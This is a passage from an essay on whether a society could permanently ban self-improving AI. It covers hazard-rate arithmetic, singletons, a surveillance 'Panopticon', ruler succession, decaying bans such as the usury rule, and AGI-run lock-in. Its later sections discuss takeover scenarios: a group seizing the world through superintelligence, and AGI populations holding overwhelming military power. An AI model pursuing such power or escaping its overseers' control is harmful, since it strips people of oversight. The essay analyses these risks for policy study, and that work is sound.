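If extinction and an intelligence explosion each have a 0.1 percent chance of happening in any year, the explosion has a 50 percent chance of coming first. That chance rises to 91 percent if extinction is ten times less likely than an explosion in any year, and falls to 9 percent if it is ten times more likely. A society that gets better at surviving pandemics and wars without improving its ban therefore makes an eventual explosion more likely.

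If both hazards fall fast enough, neither an explosion nor extinction may ever happen. Suppose each hazard starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves at the end of each century. Over all time, the two hazards add up to 0.4, which gives the civilisation a 67 percent chance of continuing indefinitely without an explosion. The remaining 33 percent is split equally between explosion and extinction.

Bostrom gives reasons why the risk of extinction might fall once humanity gets through the next few centuries. One is that superintelligence could guide civilisation, but this wouldn't help people who had refused to build it. Another is that people might settle other planets and star systems, so that no single disaster could reach everyone. But distant settlements would be hard to police. A message from the nearest star takes more than four years to arrive, so if a colony there had an intelligence explosion,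 Earth might learn of it only after the explosion was over.

A civilisation that stayed on Earth would be easier to police, but the sun will probably make the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years. To have a 90 percent chance of avoiding an intelligence explosion until then, the civilisation would have to keep the annual risk to about one in ten billion on average.

### Removing the rivals

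Even after every country has joined a ban, an intelligence explosion could start if a country leaves, a group builds the machines in secret, or the people in charge change their minds. A singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, would deal with the first danger. Bostrom (2006) writes in *What is a Singleton?* that a world government on Earth is not a singleton if independent space colonies are within reach.

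A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic republic, but it doesn't need a government. Bostrom describes a moral code that requires its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow the code and can recognise other followers, joining becomes worthwhile for everyone else, and the code may spread to the whole world. A code against self-improving AI could forbid trade with anyone who works on it, or with anyone who trades with such people.

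A boycott would be an inexpensive way to enforce a ban against anyone who needs customers and suppliers. It would be much weaker against a group that already had enough computers, because a boycott takes time to hurt. If the group expected its machines to make it self-sufficient within a year, it might not care about losing its trading partners.

The features of a singleton that Bostrom considers dangerous would also help it avoid an intelligence explosion. A singleton has no rivals to invade it and no neighbours to take in its emigrants, supply it with new technology or give its reformers something to copy. Bostrom thinks one "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technology let it suppress every internal challenge.

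He also thinks that humanity will more likely than not form a singleton eventually, continuing a trend from hunting bands to nation states and international organisations. This makes premise 4 less secure over the long run, because competition between societies might end. But a singleton might not ban self-improving AI. Bostrom's examples of singletons include a superintelligent machine and a group that takes over the world because it was first to build one. To prevent an intelligence explosion, a singleton would have to form before one happened and choose not to allow it.

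### Watching everyone

Even in a world order without rivals, a few people could try to build machine intelligence in secret. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

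That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law. No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. Motives also vary widely. Many people and states act out of self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

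Permanently preventing an intelligence explosion requires the two capacities that Nick Bostrom thinks would protect a vulnerable world, extremely effective policing and strong global governance. This is true even though an intelligence explosion might turn out well, and so isn't necessarily what he calls a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom shows how hard it could be to suppress a dangerous technology by imagining that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The government could close every physics department, but the expelled students would wonder why, and some would work it out. Foreign scientists would discover the method independently. Confiscating all the glass would be no easier. Self-improving AI is easier to control as long as it takes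 thousands of chips, which inspectors can count. But if software kept improving under a cap on chips, an ordinary computer might eventually be enough, and ordinary computers are nearly as common as glass.

More people would also be willing to build a self-improving machine than to commit the acts Bostrom is mainly concerned with policing, such as destroying a city. More than 99 percent of people strongly oppose those acts, but someone who builds a self-improving machine may expect it to cure every disease.

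He calls his example of sufficient policing the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing and sends anything suspicious to a human officer, who can ask questions or dispatch the police. Encryption would be useless because the cameras would see what people typed. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, the system could cover the whole world for less than 1 percent of global output. At today's population, that is about $1.2 trillion a year.

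The number of false alarms would matter as much as the price. Programming looks much the same whether it improves an AI system or a payroll system. If the software wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers would have about 8,300 cases to check daily. If it flagged one in a thousand, they would have 8.3 million. At 100 cases a day each, checking those would take 83,000 officers who understood AI research well enough to recognise it.

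The hazard from secret groups is roughly the number of attempts each year, times the share that the police miss, times the chance that a missed group succeeds. With 100 attempts, 0.1 percent missed and a 1 percent chance of success, the hazard is

100 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.001

or 0.1 percent a year. For the hazard to halve every century, this product has to halve every century too. After two thousand years it would have to be about a million times smaller. Better cameras could reduce the share missed and hostile public opinion could reduce the number of attempts, but any progress in computing makes success more likely. A permanent ban would probably have to freeze chip technology as well, and perhaps the brain research that could lead to uploading.

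The enforcers would also need oversight, since they would know more about forbidden AI research than anyone else. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system operates. This makes abuse harder but enforcement more fragile. Suppose there are five bodies that decide independently, and each has a 10 percent chance per century of wanting to build self-improving AI. If all five must agree before anyone may build it, the chance that they allow it in a given century is one in 100,000. But if all five must also agree to keep the cameras on, and each has a 10 percent chance per century of refusing, there is a 41 percent chance per century that at least one switches them off.

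A constitution could require all five bodies to agree before anyone builds machine intelligence, but only a majority of them to enforce the ban. The bodies would still have to remain independent, which is hard to arrange when their members are exposed to the same ideas, because a popular new philosophy could persuade all five at once.

### Rulers who have to be replaced

The people in charge might be the hardest source of danger to remove. The economist Bryan Caplan asked whether a worldwide totalitarian state could last, and Bet On It's *What the Future Holds* gives his main argument. The best-known totalitarian regimes were short-lived. Hitler's lost a war and fell in less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began moving towards a market economy after Mao died. Caplan wondered whether totalitarianism is inherently short-lived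 or whether this was an accident that future rulers could learn to avoid.

He thinks a regime's survival depends mainly on succession, because it lasts only if each ruler's successor still believes in it. As long as freer countries exist, a totalitarian state has to let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and leaders who do learn from them may lose their faith. A world government would remove this problem because there would be no freer country to learn from. Ilya Somin, a law professor who writes for The Volokh Conspiracy, similarly points out that a global totalitarian regime would have no rival to overthrow it and no free society to show its subjects an alternative.

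Neither Caplan nor Somin considers a lasting totalitarian world government likely. Caplan, writing in Econlib (2008), gave a 5 percent chance that one will emerge within a thousand years and then last at least another thousand. Somin guessed that even if a world government existed, the chance of it becoming totalitarian within a century or two would be far below 50 percent. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* estimates the risk at below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. Such a regime might also want self-improving AI, and even if it banned it, a ban lasting a thousand years would not be permanent.

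Longer lives would reduce the number of successions. Bostrom notes that a person who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average. Suppose each new ruler has a 5 percent chance of lifting the ban. If rulers last 25 years, there are 400 changes in ten thousand years, and the chance that the ban survives them all is about one in 800 million. With rulers who last a thousand years, there are only ten changes and the chance is 60 percent, but it falls to 0.6 percent over a hundred thousand years. Even a ruler who never aged could die in an accident or decide to lift the ban, so longer lives would lower the risk in any given year without making it fall towards zero.

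A democracy has the same problem in a milder but more frequent form. Voters replace the government every few years, and new voters gradually replace the old ones. No single person can end the ban by changing their mind, but a majority can lift it openly and legally.

### Rules that people pass on

Some rules have outlasted every government that existed when they began. Jews have kept dietary laws for more than two thousand years, mostly without a state to enforce them. Parents taught their children, and neighbours noticed who complied. If people took a ban on thinking machines as seriously, it might not need a world police force or a dictator to enforce it.

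A ban could also become more secure during its first few generations. AI researchers would retire without training replacements, and the most advanced chip factories would close. People who had grown up without AI would not miss it. Inspectors whose careers depended on the ban would defend it, forming the kind of interest group that Mokyr blames for blocking new technology. If these effects were strong, the hazard might well halve in a century or two.

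It is harder to see why it would keep halving. Jewish dietary laws survive among those who keep them even though many Jews eat pork, but a single violation could defeat a ban on self-improving AI.

A permanent ban can't rely on everyone forgetting how AI works, because inspectors need some of that knowledge to recognise someone who is rediscovering it, and one of them might use it. In his story about easy nuclear weapons, Bostrom expects that people would either still remember the method after civilisation collapsed or rediscover it when they returned to physics.

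Rules against profitable activities also tend to loosen in practice while their wording stays the same. The medieval Catholic Church condemned charging interest on loans, and in 1179 a council denied notorious moneylenders communion and Christian burial. But merchants needed credit, so they hid interest in currency exchanges and in contracts that resembled partnerships, and theologians accepted more and more exceptions. From 1830, Rome told priests not to trouble people who charged moderate interest allowed by law.

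That ban lasted in some form for about 650 years, even though it cost many people money, and it ended without anyone overthrowing the Church. A ban on AI research could wear away the same way, through an exception for medical software, another for weather forecasting, and a gradual change in what counts as AI. Each exception might be reasonable, and there may be no single year in which the ban visibly fails.

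### What AGI would add

Death, new generations and changing interpretations therefore seem to give human institutions a minimum hazard. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these causes. They call the result lock-in, meaning that institutions or values persist for a very long time with little chance of reversal. They think institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

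The first part of their argument is about storage. Computers can keep many copies of a file, compare them regularly and replace any that have changed. Suppose each copy has an independent 1 percent chance of corruption every year, and the majority version always wins. With one copy, the yearly hazard is 1 percent, but with three it is 0.03 percent, because at least two have to fail in the same year. With eleven it is less than one in two billion. If an institution added a few copies every century, the yearly hazard would fall fast enough for its sum over all future years to stay finite.

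People can preserve a text, as scribes did with scripture, but its readers change. With AGI, an institution could preserve the readers too, by storing complete copies of the AI systems that originally interpreted its rules. It could then consult these copies about cases the founders never imagined. If a system in use started giving different answers, others could compare it with the stored version and reset it.

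AGI could also enforce a ban, in place of soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. A population of AI systems with the same goals could copy itself as needed instead of training new recruits. If it also had overwhelming economic and military power, no rival could interrupt it.

This argument assumes that engineers could reliably give AGI the goals they wanted, and that no single flaw affected all the copies. Eleven copies offer little protection against an error they all contain from the start. Nobody has tested any of this. Holden Karnofsky has argued that advanced AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he names lock-in as a weak point of his case and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

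If Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are right, a society that wants to keep machine intelligence out permanently may be able to use AGI to make its rules permanent, but it would first have to build the machine intelligence it meant to exclude. Otherwise it has to rely on people, whose institutions have always changed. If AGI could not make the rules permanent either, the society would have no known way to do so.

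### Limited AI, and AGI that never improves

The obvious compromise is to use AI that is good enough for police work but too limited to do AI research. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that humanity should prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence and build other things instead. The software in Bostrom's Panopticon is limited AI that could help enforce this, since it only has to classify what people are doing and alert an officer.

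Limited AI could greatly reduce the danger from secret groups, but human rulers would still control it and could lift the ban. Suppose it cuts the hazard from secret groups to 0.05 percent a year and that hazard then halves every century, while the chance that the rulers lift the ban stays at 0.05 percent a year. The secret groups would add at most 0.1 to the total hazard, while the rulers would add 0.5 every thousand years. The ban would have a 55 percent chance of lasting a thousand years and a 0.6 percent chance of lasting ten thousand.

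If lawbreakers found ways to disguise AI research, the authorities would also have to improve the police software, which would itself require AI research. An agency with a good reason to keep improving its AI, and the only legal right to do so, is a likely place for an intelligence explosion to start. The authorities could avoid this by freezing the technology available to everyone, so that the old software stayed good enough, but that would be a much wider halt than a ban on AI.

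Society could also build AGI and forbid it to improve itself or any other AI system. This would let machine intelligence in, but it could still avoid an intelligence explosion because AI would never start improving AI. The AGI would enforce the ban on everyone, including itself. Of the arrangements considered here, only this one has a plausible way to keep the hazard falling fast enough forever, because error correction could protect the AGI's goal of not improving.

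Getting there would be difficult. Companies already use AI to do part of their AI research, so developers would have to complete the last steps to AGI by human effort, or at least without letting the process accelerate. They would also have to get its goals right with the methods they had at the time, since later improvements would be illegal. And a system that can recognise every kind of AI research can probably do it too, so only its goals would prevent it from starting an intelligence explosion, for instance if it met a threat it could not handle in its present form.

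All of these arrangements face Bostrom's fourth difficulty, that whatever makes a refusal permanent must not itself transform the human condition. He raised it against the idea that human life might stay at roughly its present level for ever. He counts a very long life expectancy among the signs of a "posthuman" condition, so a society whose rulers lived for a thousand years might be posthuman if their subjects lived as long. Life in the Panopticon might also count as posthuman.

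Despite this difficulty, a thoroughly transformed society could still refuse to have an intelligence explosion. The difficulty matters to people who want to avoid one so that human life can continue much as it is. Their best hope may be an enforcer that hardly anybody notices. Bostrom imagines a machine that is almost undetectable in daily life and only maintains a few background conditions, such as security. But this machine would be superintelligent, and it is unclear whether AGI that had to stay near the human level could watch the whole world so discreetly.
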